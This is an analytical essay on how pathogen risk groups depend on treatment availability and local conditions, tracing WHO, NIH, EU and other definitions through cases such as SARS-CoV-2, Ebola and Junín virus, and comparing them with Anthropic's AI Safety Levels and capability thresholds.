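# Risk groups that depend on treatment and local conditions, and what they imply for frontier AI levels

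## Risk groups, biosafety levels and AI capability levels

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) placed SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes the disease, in risk group 3, the second highest of four classes for microbes. In December 2024, the NIH moved the virus down to risk group 2, a change it explained in *Biosafety Considerations for Research Involving SARS-CoV-2*.

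The virus had mutated in between, but NIH did not distinguish between strains, so a sample frozen in the spring of 2020 moved down a class even though the sample itself had not changed. The reclassification was based partly on conditions outside the laboratory. Besides new data on the virus, a government working group had reviewed the population's immunity and the availability of countermeasures, meaning vaccines, drugs and other ways to prevent or treat the disease. What such a class describes also matters for AI, because the AI company Anthropic modeled its safety levels on those of biology laboratories.

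### The four risk groups

Authorities classify pathogens (microbes that cause disease) into risk groups, from 1 (lowest risk) to 4 (highest). Some countries call them "hazard groups" instead. The World Health Organization (WHO) publishes general definitions of the groups and leaves each country or region to draw up its own list. WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual* (2004) gave each group two ratings, one for the danger to the infected person and one for the danger to the community, and restricted the scheme to laboratory work.

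Group 1 agents pose no or low risk to individuals and the community. They rarely make anyone ill, and include the harmless strain of *E. coli* that students grow in teaching laboratories. Group 2 agents, such as *Salmonella*, a common cause of food poisoning, pose a moderate risk to the individual and a low risk to the community. Group 3 agents pose a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community. The bacterium that causes tuberculosis is a standard example. The low community risk is surprising for a disease that spreads through the air, but makes more sense given that drugs can usually cure it. NIH also places the SARS virus of 2003 and the MERS virus, two relatives of SARS-CoV-2, in this group. Group 4 agents, such as Ebola virus, pose a high risk to both individuals and the community.

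The tuberculosis case suggests that risk groups depend on more than the severity of a disease. The definitions also mention treatment and prevention, and WHO asks countries to weigh local conditions such as immunity and hygiene.

### The four biosafety levels

A biosafety level describes a laboratory. It is a package of facilities, equipment and working practices, again numbered from 1 to 4, and each level adds to the one below it. Much of the difference between levels concerns aerosols, particles or droplets fine enough for someone to breathe in, which ordinary steps such as pipetting and spinning samples in a centrifuge can produce unnoticed. The main defense against them on the bench is the biological safety cabinet, an enclosed workspace with its own ventilation. WHO's 2004 scheme looks like this:

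| Biosafety level | Typical laboratory | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic teaching and research | Good technique on an open bench |
| 2 | Primary health services, diagnosis, research | Protective clothing, a biohazard sign, a safety cabinet for work that may create aerosols |
| 3 | Special diagnosis and research | Special clothing, controlled access, inward airflow, a safety cabinet or similar device for all work |
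| 4 | Units for dangerous pathogens | Airlock entry, a shower on the way out, filtered air, special waste disposal, sealed cabinets or pressurized suits |

### Why a group is not a level

WHO's manual lists risk groups 1 to 4 beside biosafety levels 1 to 4, but cautions that the table "relates but does not 'equate'" the two. In WHO's example, a group 2 agent generally calls for a level 2 laboratory. If a particular experiment generates concentrated aerosols, however, a level 3 laboratory may be the better choice because it contains aerosols better, even though the agent is still in group 2. The choice of laboratory depends on a professional's assessment of the work being done.

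NIH's rules are similar. A safety committee at each institution starts from the agent's risk group, then considers how researchers will modify and handle the agent before it sets a biosafety level. The level usually matches the risk group number, but it can be higher or lower. At present, the committee needs NIH's approval to set a lower one. A draft policy that NIH (2026) published in August would let committees lower the level for group 2 agents by themselves, but NIH would still make the first decision on agents in groups 3 and 4.

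Universities set different containment levels for SARS-CoV-2 after NIH lowered its risk group. Virginia Tech's *Updated Guidance Regarding Risk Group of SARS-CoV-2* (2025) dates NIH's change to December 20, 2024. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention lowered its own recommendation the same day. In its *Laboratory Biosafety Guidelines for working with SARS-CoV-2* (2024), the agency now advises at least biosafety level 2, down from level 3 in its interim advice of 2020, and tells each laboratory to assess its own site and activities. UCLA (2025), the University of California, Los Angeles, set animal biosafety level 2 for all animal studies, with extra precautions such as fitted N95 masks. ISMMS (2025), the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York, kept all work with live animals at animal biosafety level 3. For work outside animals, both schools chose an informal "2+", which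 at UCLA means level 2 with additions such as respirators and double gloves.

Both schools have read the risk group correctly, but they disagree about how much protection a given kind of work needs, which cannot be determined from the risk group alone.

Even so, people kept treating risk groups and biosafety levels as one scale. In the foreword to its *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020), WHO blamed the earlier presentation for a "misconception" that an agent's risk group directly corresponds to a laboratory's biosafety level. It rebuilt the manual around three sets of measures (core requirements, heightened control measures and maximum containment measures) and told laboratories to choose among them by assessing the work at hand. American guidance still uses the four biosafety levels, but the risk groups may be less secure there. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), open until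 October 19, 2026, invites views on the "continued utility" of risk groups, as opposed to biosafety levels, as a baseline for risk assessment. NIH's proposed timeline (2026) puts the final policy in fall 2026.

### Hazard and risk

The distinction between group and level rests on an older one between hazard and risk. A hazard is something with the potential to cause harm, whether or not anyone is exposed to it. Risk combines the likelihood of a harmful event with its severity. WHO illustrates the difference with a vial of blood that contains Ebola virus. The virus is among the most dangerous known, but the vial poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. The hazard is the same wherever the vial is, but the risk is small if it is locked in a freezer and large if an untrained worker opens it on a bench.

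By these definitions, "risk group" is something of a misnomer. The scheme is meant to rank agents before anyone knows which laboratory will handle them or what work it will do with them, which looks much more like ranking hazards than risks. NIH's own list is titled "Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard" ("etiologic" means disease-causing).

A microbe's risk group can depend on conditions outside both the microbe and the laboratory. NIH's working group considered population immunity and the supply of vaccines, which are features of the wider world into which the virus might escape. A group could therefore change even if the microbe and scientists' knowledge of it stayed the same. This doesn't fit the division suggested above, in which the group captures only the hazard that comes with the microbe, and a risk assessment adds the procedure, the room and the skill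 of the staff.

### Frontier models, thresholds and safeguards

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model that ranks among the most capable of its time. Most are large language models or grew out of them. Developers train large language models on enormous amounts of text, and the resulting systems can answer questions, write software and use other programs to carry out longer tasks. Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on what other models exist, so it loses that status when better ones appear, even though its own abilities have not declined.

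An AI model that can explain virology to a student might also help someone build a biological weapon, and a model that finds flaws in software can help attackers as well as defenders. Developers therefore set capability thresholds, which are stated abilities that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. A developer can safeguard its model by training it to refuse dangerous requests, running classifiers (separate programs that scan requests and answers for harmful content) and limiting who may use it. It can also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because a thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's other protections.

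In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which centered on a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs) "modeled loosely" on the US government's biosafety levels. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously pose no risk of catastrophe, such as a program that only plays chess, and required no special measures. ASL-2 was for models with early signs of dangerous abilities but no likely way to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic placed its then-current model, Claude 2, at this level. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early abilities to act and spread on their own. It required, among other things, enough security that criminals and other non-state attackers would be unlikely to steal the model's weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and higher levels to be defined later.

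Anthropic has described the structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model shows certain dangerous capabilities, then certain measures must follow. In later versions of the policy, Anthropic named the two halves Capability Thresholds and Required Safeguards.

An ASL is closer to a biosafety level than to a risk group. According to a footnote in the 2023 policy, "ASL-N" refers primarily to a set of safety measures, just as a biosafety level does, and only colloquially to a model that needs those measures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) likewise defined its ASL Standards as technical and operational measures. The capability threshold is closer to a risk group, since it sorts models by what they can do. In conversation, though, people speak of "an ASL-3 model" and so conflate the threshold with the safeguards, much as people in biology conflated risk groups with biosafety levels.

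The comparison is loose in other ways too. Anthropic pointed out that the highest biosafety levels apply to pathogens that exist today, whereas its own higher levels concerned systems that nobody had yet built. The AI scheme also leaves less room for local judgment. In biosafety, a committee considers the planned experiment as well as the risk group before setting the biosafety level, and two universities can reach different answers about the same virus. In the 2023 if-then scheme, the measures apply directly once a model crosses the threshold.

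### Baseline and uplift

Judging whether an AI model makes a catastrophe more likely requires a baseline, which is what a person could do without that model. In its 2023 policy, Anthropic used the existing level of risk from sources such as search engines and textbooks as the baseline. Uplift is how much better a person does at a task with the model than without it.

Suppose, for illustration, that a novice with a textbook and a search engine can complete two of the ten steps in a laboratory procedure, and five with a model's help. The uplift is three steps. If better search engines later allow the same novice to complete four steps without the model, and still five with it, the uplift falls to one step even though the model hasn't changed. Any threshold that a developer states in terms of uplift is therefore relative, at least implicitly, to the tools people already have.

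### The agent, or the agent in its surroundings?

Biologists and AI developers thus both face the question of whether a hazard class describes the agent alone or the agent in its surroundings. People usually talk as if it describes the agent alone. When UCLA implemented the new classification of SARS-CoV-2, it told its researchers that a risk group reflects the "intrinsic risk of the agent", which would make the group a fact about the virus itself. On that view, the virus was presumably a group 2 agent all along, and the 2020 rating was a cautious overestimate. This view has some support, because the early guidance was explicitly interim and the properties of the virus were then largely unknown. But it leaves no obvious role for population immunity and countermeasures, which NIH says its working group reviewed. If the class also takes the surroundings into account, both ratings could have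 been correct when they were made.

Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed that an AI model which first merited ASL-3 measures might later drop to ASL-2 if society's biological or cyber defenses improved. Such a drop is an ordinary update if the level describes the model in its surroundings, but if it describes the model alone, the level should stay the same, because the model can still do everything it could before.

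## How the WHO and NIH definitions use treatment and prevention

Whether a risk group describes a microbe alone or a microbe in its surroundings depends partly on how authorities word their definitions. WHO and NIH both mention treatment and prevention, but they use them differently. WHO's definitions appear in its 2004 manual. The American ones date from a notice in the US government's official journal, NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996). NIH (2024) kept them in the current edition of the NIH Guidelines, its rules for institutions that receive NIH support for research on engineered DNA and RNA. In shortened form, the two sets look like this:

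| Group | WHO | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlikely to cause disease in people or animals | No association with disease in healthy adults |
| 2 | Can cause disease but is unlikely to be a serious hazard; effective treatment and prevention "are available" and the risk of spread is limited | Disease is rarely serious; prevention or treatment is "often available" |
| 3 | Usually causes serious disease but does not ordinarily spread between individuals; effective treatment and prevention "are available" | Disease is serious or lethal; prevention or treatment "may be available" |
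| 4 | Usually causes serious disease and spreads readily, directly or indirectly; effective treatment and prevention are "not usually available" | Likely to cause serious or lethal disease; prevention or treatment is "not usually available" |

WHO defines its risk groups by how serious the disease is, whether it spreads, and whether countermeasures exist. NIH leaves spread out of its main text and mentions it only in an appendix, where it added the labels "low community risk" to group 3 and "high community risk" to group 4.

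Countermeasures matter more in NIH's definitions than in WHO's. In NIH's main text, groups 3 and 4 both contain agents of serious or lethal disease. The wording differs slightly, with group 3 agents "associated with" such disease and group 4 agents "likely to cause" it, but someone classifying an agent has little besides countermeasures to tell the groups apart. Under WHO's definitions, they can also consider how readily the agent spreads.

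Countermeasures matter much less for separating group 2 from group 3 than for separating group 3 from group 4. WHO describes treatment the same way in groups 2 and 3. NIH says countermeasures are "often" available for group 2 and "may be" available for group 3, and those descriptions overlap. The main difference is how serious the disease is. Going by the wording alone, a new drug could move an agent down from group 4, but it could move one from group 3 to group 2 only if the disease also became less serious.

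However, countermeasures can affect a pathogen's risk group through the judgment of severity as well as through the clause that mentions them, because they can make a disease less serious. When NIH moved SARS-CoV-2 from group 3 to group 2, the new group fit the definition only if COVID-19 was now "rarely serious", and vaccination had presumably helped to make it so. Rabies is a starker case because NIH put all strains of the virus in group 2 even though the disease is almost always fatal once symptoms begin. That placement makes sense if "rarely serious" describes what happens to an exposed person who is vaccinated in time, but it is hard to explain if the phrase describes the untreated disease.

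### "Often", "may be" and "not usually"

NIH's three qualifiers sound like points on a scale, but they make quite different demands on someone who has to place an agent.

NIH defines group 2 agents as ones for which treatment or prevention is "often available", which describes what is typical but doesn't require it. The group includes rhinoviruses, the most frequent cause of the common cold, even though they have no vaccine or specific cure. The disease is mild enough that this hardly matters. WHO requires that effective treatment and prevention "are available", a stricter condition that rhinoviruses don't literally meet.

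The phrase "may be available" in the definition of group 3 excludes almost no diseases. It fits a disease with an excellent vaccine, and NIH evidently thinks it can also fit one with no countermeasure at all. NIH's group 3 includes the agents of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease and kuru. Prions (misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold) cause both of these brain diseases, which are fatal and have no treatment that stops them.

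"Not usually available", in group 4, is a stronger claim. Anyone who puts an agent in that group is claiming that people ordinarily have no way to prevent or treat the disease. "Usually" allows exceptions, such as an experimental drug that a few patients receive. But if a reliable vaccine comes into general use, the claim becomes false and the agent no longer fits the group.

Together, these qualifiers mostly lower an agent's risk group rather than raise it. A good countermeasure is a reason to take an agent out of group 4, but an agent without one does not have to be in group 4, because group 3 can also include agents that cause untreatable diseases.

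It is also unclear whether "often" and "usually" refer to diseases or to occasions. If they refer to diseases, the definition of group 4 means that most diseases in the group lack a countermeasure. The clause then describes the group as a whole, and a drug shortage in one country has no bearing on any agent's class. If they refer to occasions, the definition means that most people who need a countermeasure for a given disease cannot get one. The clause is then a test for each agent, and the result could change with the supply. NIH assigns agents to groups one at a time, which suggests a test for each agent, but it publishes a single list for all the institutions it funds, regardless of local supply.

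The WHO and NIH definitions also differ in whether they join treatment and prevention with "and" or "or". NIH asks for "preventive or therapeutic interventions", so a vaccine alone is enough. WHO asks for "effective treatment and preventive measures", which taken literally means both. A disease with a good vaccine but no cure would clearly meet NIH's condition, but might not meet WHO's. WHO is also stricter in requiring countermeasures to be "effective". NIH's definitions don't include that word, so in principle even a weak drug could meet NIH's condition.

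### Two combinations that WHO leaves undefined

An agent of serious disease either spreads readily or does not, and countermeasures for it either are available or are not. That makes four combinations, but WHO's definitions cover only two of them:

| Agent of serious disease | Countermeasures available | Countermeasures not usually available |
|---|---|---|
| Does not ordinarily spread between individuals | Group 3 | Not defined |
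| Spreads readily between individuals | Not defined | Group 4 |

Real diseases fall into both gaps. Tuberculosis is treatable but contagious, so it does not match WHO's statement that group 3 agents do not ordinarily spread between individuals. Prion diseases have no treatment but do not ordinarily spread between people.

For such agents, whoever assigns the risk group has to decide which criterion matters more. Going by spread would put the tuberculosis bacterium in group 4 and prions in group 3, and going by countermeasures would do the reverse. NIH put both in group 3. This fits a third rule, which puts an agent of serious disease in group 4 if it both spreads readily and lacks countermeasures, and in group 3 otherwise.

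But neither authority states that rule, and NIH's list does not follow it consistently. Its group 4 includes the tick-borne encephalitis viruses, which people mostly catch from ticks. These viruses fit the rule only if a tick bite counts as indirect spread between individuals. The definitions seem to have guided the people who drew up the list without settling every case.

The gaps also mean that, on a strict reading, new countermeasures can leave a contagious virus outside every risk group. Suppose researchers develop an effective vaccine and an effective drug for a group 4 virus that spreads readily. The virus no longer meets WHO's definition of group 4, but it does not meet the definition of group 3 either, because it still spreads.

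### The definitions in the EU, Canada and Australia

Some national authorities have worded their definitions in a way that closes one of these gaps. In *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research*, Blacksell, Robinson and colleagues (2019) compared several countries' definitions as part of an argument about the bacteria that cause scrub typhus, a disease common in Asia and the Pacific. They found no universal classification, but general agreement on the principles.

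The European Union defines group 3 as agents that cause severe disease and "may present a risk of spreading to the community", but for which there is usually effective prevention or treatment. Tuberculosis easily fits this definition, and so would the imaginary virus with a new vaccine and drug. Group 4 covers agents that may present a high risk of spreading and for which there is usually no effective prevention or treatment. The United Kingdom's definitions are similar.

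The joint standard of Australia and New Zealand also allows for some spread in group 3, where agents pose a limited to moderate risk if they get into the community and effective prevention or treatment usually exists. Canada's definitions are closer to WHO's. Its group 3 agents pose a low risk of spread to the public and usually have effective treatment and preventive measures, while its group 4 agents pose a high risk of spread and usually have neither. A highly contagious but treatable disease is therefore as hard to place in Canada's groups as in WHO's, unless officials consider treatment when they judge the risk of spread.

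None of these definitions clearly covers a severe disease that doesn't spread and can't be treated. Italy's workplace safety code, Legislative Decree 81 of 2008, places an agent that could fit either of two groups in the higher one. Under this rule, both undefined combinations in WHO's definitions would go in group 4. The rule would matter less for the EU's definitions, where it would mainly affect untreatable diseases that don't spread.

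A rule like Italy's is cautious, and it saves officials from arguing over which criterion to set aside. It also makes classification depend heavily on gaps in the wording. Two agents could end up in the same group, one because it is contagious and untreatable and the other only because it matched no definition. The higher group brings stricter controls on laboratory work, which may slow research on treatments that would justify a lower group.

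### Local prevention and local treatment

In its one-line definitions, WHO says that countermeasures "are available" but doesn't say where. Just after the definitions, the manual gives four factors for countries to use in drawing up their own lists. Two are the "local availability" of effective preventive measures and of effective treatment. The others are how readily the microbe causes disease, and how it spreads and which hosts it can infect. WHO says that spread and host range may depend on local conditions such as immunity and hygiene.

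Preventive measures, as WHO defines them, include vaccines, antibody injections given in advance to protect people, clean food and water, and control of the animals that harbor a disease or the insects and ticks that carry it. A government could therefore improve on this factor without buying medicine, for example by treating its water supply or draining the pools where mosquitoes breed.

Treatment includes antibiotics, antiviral drugs and other medicines that act against an infection. WHO also counts vaccination after exposure as treatment, though people usually think of vaccines as prevention. Antibody injections are listed as both, presumably because doctors can give them before or after exposure. WHO also warns countries to consider that strains resistant to existing drugs may emerge. A drug that works well today might therefore count for less if resistance to it seems likely.

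Because of the word "local", two countries can both follow WHO's instructions, and both be right about a bacterium, yet put it in different groups. Suppose the bacterium causes serious disease and rarely spreads between people. One country has a reliable supply of the only antibiotic that works against it, and another has none. Officials in the first country can put it in group 3 because they have an effective treatment. In the second country it falls into one of the undefined combinations, and officials could reasonably choose group 4.

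WHO presumably expects national lists to differ, because it asks each country to weigh its own hospitals and water supply. In practice, countries may not make this assessment. Blacksell and colleagues noted that many regions where scrub typhus is endemic (regularly present in the population) have few biosafety rules of their own. Their governments often look to American or British rules, and donors often require laboratories to meet specific biosafety guidelines before releasing funds. A country that copies a foreign list also adopts its assumptions about which treatments people can get.

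Local treatment matters again after a country has settled its list of risk groups. WHO tells laboratories assessing a particular experiment to consider the local availability of prevention and treatment along with the agent's risk group. NIH also includes the availability of a vaccine or treatment among the factors for choosing a containment level, and calls it an "agent factor", although it is not a trait of the microbe.

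This could lead a laboratory to count the same drug twice, once in the risk group and again when choosing precautions. The laboratory can avoid this if the risk group reflects what is generally available in the country and the laboratory then asks only whether its own staff can get the drug in time. Neither set of rules makes this distinction explicitly.

### The healthy adult

NIH says its risk groups rank agents by their "relative pathogenicity for healthy adult humans". Pathogenicity is a microbe's ability to cause disease. A drug that cures an infection does not change that ability, yet three of the four NIH definitions mention prevention or treatment.

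The healthy adult is one of the classification's reference conditions, the circumstances it assumes. Without such an assumption, a microbe's class would vary with the person it infected. NIH says that its groups do not account for people who are unusually susceptible, for example because of an existing illness, a weakened immune system or pregnancy. Institutions have to handle those cases separately, for instance through medical checks for laboratory staff.

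The NIH definition is lopsided because it leaves out differences between people that would make a microbe more dangerous, but includes medicine that makes it less dangerous. This may make practical sense, because a healthy adult is a fair stand-in for the typical laboratory worker, who can usually get treatment quickly. But the risk group then describes how dangerous the microbe is to a healthy adult with access to modern medicine, which is more than "pathogenicity" normally means.

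The healthy-adult standard helped settle a dispute while NIH was revising its list in 1995. Some members of its advisory committee wanted a separate "moderate risk" tier for certain animal viruses, a few of which can infect human cells. Nelson Wivel, the director of NIH's recombinant DNA office, replied that nobody had shown these viruses to cause disease in healthy adults, so they met the definition of group 1. The committee accepted a single list, but NIH still recommended the containment appropriate to group 2 for the viruses that can infect human cells. Treatment played no part in this argument, which was about whether the viruses cause disease.

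The current Guidelines describe the scheme more accurately in a later passage, where NIH says that it assigns groups on the basis of agents' ability to cause disease "and the available treatments for such disease". This statement, which was not in the corresponding passage of the 1996 notice, makes treatment a second criterion alongside pathogenicity, which is how the definitions had always worked. But NIH kept the older phrase about relative pathogenicity, so the Guidelines now describe what the groups measure in two different ways.

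### How NIH arrived at its wording

The 1996 definitions began with a request in June 1993, when Diane Fleming, the president of the Mid-Atlantic Biological Safety Association, asked NIH to update the old appendix in which it classified microbes. Her association supplied a new version. That September, NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee endorsed the classification in the government's main biosafety handbook, but declined to adopt the association's version until the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and NIH's safety division had agreed to it.

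The committee discussed the matter again in December 1994 and recommended asking the public for comments. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1995) set out the proposed text in February. In March the committee voted 17 to 0 to defer approval, because other parts of the Guidelines had to change to match the new appendix. A subcommittee finished the text in May. In June the committee approved it, again by 17 to 0, on condition that NIH add a section on animal viruses. The revision took effect in December 1995, and NIH published it in January 1996.

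The definitions changed substantially during those months. In its February proposal, NIH took its table of risk groups from WHO's manual. The table defined group 3 agents as ones that do "not ordinarily spread from one infected individual to another" and group 4 agents as ones that spread readily. Effective countermeasures "are available" for group 3, though the proposal required treatment "or" prevention, while WHO's 2004 manual requires treatment "and" prevention. If NIH had adopted this table, its definitions would have had the same two gaps as WHO's.

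In the final version, NIH dropped spread from the definitions and changed "are available" to "may be available" for group 3. These changes closed the gaps, because an agent of serious disease no longer has to match a group on both spread and countermeasures. But they also blurred the boundary between groups 3 and 4, since an untreatable disease can now fit either. NIH's account of the meetings does not explain the changes. Perhaps the subcommittee that finished the text in May made them.

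The appendix's title also changed. The February proposal classified agents "on the Basis of Risk", but the final version went back to the older phrase, "on the Basis of Hazard". The proposal had described a risk group as the result of a rough risk assessment based on "agent characteristics".

It is less clear whether the American classification before 1995 had a treatment clause. According to NIH, much of the old appendix came from a 1974 CDC publication that sorted microbes into classes. An agent list from Loyola University Chicago, *institutional biosafety reviewable agents*, still uses the older classes, and some of its entries depend on what the researcher plans to do. For example, yellow fever virus has an entry for experiments in which researchers inoculate animals or study transmission. A fifth class contains animal pathogens that the government barred from the country.

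These entries reflect the type of experiment and the rules on imports, and none of them mentions treatment. This is only indirect evidence, since the definitions behind a list can mention drugs even if the entries do not. Still, the entries suggest that the old scheme mixed the microbe with the laboratory work, and that the new one separates them but takes the state of medicine into account. The treatment clauses in the 1995 proposal, at least, came from WHO.

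### The draft policy of 2026

NIH has not yet replaced these definitions. In September 2026, its web page *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* still described the existing Guidelines as current and the draft policy published in August as their eventual replacement. The new policy would take effect six months after NIH publishes the final version.

The draft keeps the four risk groups, but where the current Guidelines define each one in a sentence, the corresponding passage lists the factors that determine an agent's group. NIH divides these factors into "pathogen characteristics" and "population impacts". Pathogen characteristics include the severity of the illness, the share of patients who die, the dose needed to cause infection and the rate of transmission, so spread is again a criterion. Population impacts include immunity, the availability of countermeasures, vulnerable groups and the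 burden on health care systems.

This passage states much more openly that a risk group depends on more than the microbe, but it doesn't explain how to combine the factors. Under the 1996 wording, someone classifying an agent could at least ask whether countermeasures were "not usually available". Two people using the draft could agree on every fact about an agent and still disagree about its group, because one gives more weight to the death rate and the other to the vaccine. It is also unclear how a population's vulnerable groups can affect an agent's class, since the draft's next paragraph still bases the class on the potential effect on "a healthy human adult".

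The risk group would still affect how research is reviewed. Under the draft, NIH would let a single member of an institution's biosafety committee approve research on unmodified group 2 agents, while research on group 3 and 4 agents would go to the full committee. Research on unmodified group 1 agents would fall outside the policy. If a new vaccine moved an agent from group 3 to group 2, experiments with that agent could therefore go ahead after a lighter review.

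The draft also repeats the older view that risk groups describe "the biological properties of the agent" when NIH explains why they are not equivalent to biosafety levels. But by the draft's own list of factors, a virus's group depends partly on the supply of vaccines and the burden on hospitals, which are not biological properties of the virus.

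## What counts as an available treatment

WHO, NIH and the European Union all use the word "available" in their risk group definitions, but the definitions don't say what makes a treatment or vaccine available. In practice the word covers at least six conditions, and a countermeasure can meet some of them without the others:

| Condition | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The countermeasure exists | Researchers have only candidates under test |
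| A regulator has licensed it | Patients can get it only in a trial or under emergency rules |
| It works well enough | Many treated patients still die, or the product covers only one of several related viruses |
| It is in stock locally | The only doses are in another country |
| Staff can give it in time | Patients arrive when the infection is already advanced |
| It reaches the people at risk | Nobody knows who was exposed, or those people refuse it or can't safely take it |

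A countermeasure doesn't have to meet these conditions in order. Doctors sometimes give an unlicensed vaccine in an outbreak, while a licensed one may be out of stock. A countermeasure can also stop being available, for instance when a microbe becomes resistant to the only drug that works against it. So two officials who say a disease "has a treatment" could mean different things.

### Laboratory staff and the public

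Availability also depends on who needs the countermeasure. Few people work with any given pathogen, and their employer knows who they are, so it can vaccinate them before they start. If one of them notices a needlestick or a spill, a doctor can begin treatment within hours.

If the pathogen escapes, people with no connection to the laboratory need protection. They may not know they were exposed until they fall ill, and their doctors then have to recognize a disease they may never have seen. Protecting them takes far more doses than protecting laboratory staff, and a health service that can deliver them.

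The WHO and NIH definitions don't specify whether a vaccine counts as available if a laboratory holds the only fifty doses. Those doses would make the laboratory's staff much safer but not the surrounding city.

### The Ebola vaccine trial in Guinea

Ebola virus is a good test case because for decades it had no proven vaccine or specific treatment, and now it has both. During the West African epidemic of 2013 to 2016, researchers tested the vaccine rVSV-ZEBOV in Guinea and later in parts of Sierra Leone. The vaccine is an engineered animal virus that carries a surface protein from *Zaire ebolavirus*, the species that caused the epidemic.

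*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) reports the final results. Whenever a laboratory confirmed a new case, the team listed the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, then randomly assigned this whole group, or "ring", to vaccination either immediately or 21 days later. The researchers counted only illnesses that began at least ten days after the assignment, because some people had already caught the virus and the vaccine needs time to work.

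None of the 2,119 people who received the vaccine immediately fell ill after that point, compared with 16 of the 3,096 eligible people in the delayed rings. The estimated efficacy was 100% (95% confidence interval 68.9% to 100%). The interval is wide because there were few cases, and they came from only 7 of the 47 delayed rings.

The vaccine works, but it did not reach everyone at risk. The trial at first excluded children, pregnant and breastfeeding women, and severely ill people. In the rings due for immediate vaccination, about a third of eligible people did not consent. If we include some later rings that the team did not randomize, only 52% of the listed contacts received the vaccine immediately. The researchers concluded that unvaccinated people in those rings also gained some protection. But that protection depended on teams who could visit a patient's neighborhood within a day or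 two of a confirmed case and work out who had met whom.

No Ebola vaccine was licensed yet when the final results appeared in February 2017, but health teams had already used this one outside the trial. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access in response to an outbreak* describes its use during a flare-up in Guinea in 2016. According to *The ring vaccination trial*, an account of the study's design, the availability of doses was one reason for choosing this vaccine for the trial.

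Earlier experiments on monkeys suggest that the vaccine is more useful to laboratory staff than to the public. A single dose gave complete protection when given 7 to 31 days before exposure to the virus, but only partial protection when given between three days before exposure and one day after. A laboratory can vaccinate its staff a month ahead, but most people outside would get the vaccine only after an outbreak had begun, too late for some of them.

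### The PALM treatment trial

The treatments came from PALM, a trial at four Ebola treatment centers in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between November 2018 and August 2019. Staff assigned patients at random to one of four drugs, on top of supportive care such as fluids and blood transfusions. Remdesivir is an antiviral, and the other three consist of antibodies. ZMapp, an older antibody mixture, served as the control. NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019) gives these results for 673 patients:

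| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days | Share who died |
|---|---|---|
| ZMapp (control) | 84 of 169 | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 | 53% |
| mAb114 | 61 of 174 | 35% |
| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 | 34% |

REGN-EB3 joined the trial in January 2019, so its fair comparison group is the ZMapp patients who enrolled from then on, 51% of whom died. An independent board found the advantage of mAb114 and REGN-EB3 large enough to recommend stopping the trial early. No group received supportive care alone, so PALM could not directly show how much better the two antibody treatments are than no drug. *Effects of therapies for Ebola virus disease*, a later analysis that combined several trials, found through indirect comparison that both were also better than standard care.

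Timing made a large difference. Among patients who reached a center within a day of their first symptoms, 19% died, compared with 47% of those who arrived after five days. The odds of death rose by 11% with each day of delay. Patients did not arrive early or late at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. But the results by viral load also suggest that timing matters. Among patients given REGN-EB3, 11% of those who started with less virus in their blood died, compared with 64% of those who started with more.

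A laboratory worker who reports a needlestick at once would presumably fare more like the first of those two groups, if the drug is on hand. The public had much more difficulty getting the drug in time. *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* reports an overall death rate of about 67% in the outbreak, roughly double the rate among patients who received either of the two better drugs in PALM. Many of those who died had presumably fallen ill before the trial began, or never reached a center where they could get these drugs.

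### Why Ebola viruses are still in group 4

NIH amended its list of agents in April 2024, and the entry under group 4 in the notice reads simply "Ebola viruses" (Federal Register, 2024). By then the final results of the vaccine trial were seven years old. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had also approved REGN-EB3 in October 2020, according to *Use of Ebola Vaccine*, a set of American vaccine recommendations.

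Under NIH's definition, group 4 agents usually have neither a vaccine nor a treatment. Florida State University's *BSL-4* is stricter, describing the matching biosafety level as suited to agents with "no available vaccine or therapy". Taken literally, neither description fits *Zaire ebolavirus* any longer.

The entry covers more than one species, which is the best reason for leaving it alone. The vaccine carries a protein from *Zaire ebolavirus*, and the FDA approved REGN-EB3 only for disease caused by that species. Other Ebola viruses also kill people. Sudan virus, for example, had no licensed vaccine or specific treatment when NIH revised the list. Group 4 was correct for these viruses even by the most literal reading.

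This doesn't explain why *Zaire ebolavirus* itself stays in group 4, because NIH could have listed it separately, as it does for other viruses when one strain is safer than the rest. Another reason might be that the treatment has limited effect, since about a third of patients died even on the better drugs. But that would not explain why NIH disregards a vaccine that prevented every counted case in a trial.

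A stronger reason is that "available" may mean available to the public. Most people have never received the Ebola vaccine, and a city that suddenly needed it would have to bring in doses and find each patient's contacts. If NIH means available to the community, countermeasures against *Zaire ebolavirus* are still "not usually available", even though a well-run laboratory could have both the vaccine and the drugs. It is also possible that NIH never reconsidered the question. Government lists of this kind often treat the Ebola viruses as a group. In December 2024, the US government replaced "Ebola virus" on another of its lists with the whole genus *Ebolavirus*.

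### Junín virus and its vaccine strain

The argument about species can't explain the risk group of Junín virus, which causes Argentine hemorrhagic fever. Its vaccine, Candid #1, is a weakened strain of the virus. According to BMJ Best Practice's *Primary prevention*, the vaccine dates from the 1980s, is available in Argentina and has greatly reduced the disease in areas where many of the people at risk have been vaccinated. Treatment with plasma from people who have recovered lowers the death rate from between 10% and 30% to about 1%. Even so, NIH's 2024 list kept wild Junín virus in group 4 and put Candid #1 in group 2.

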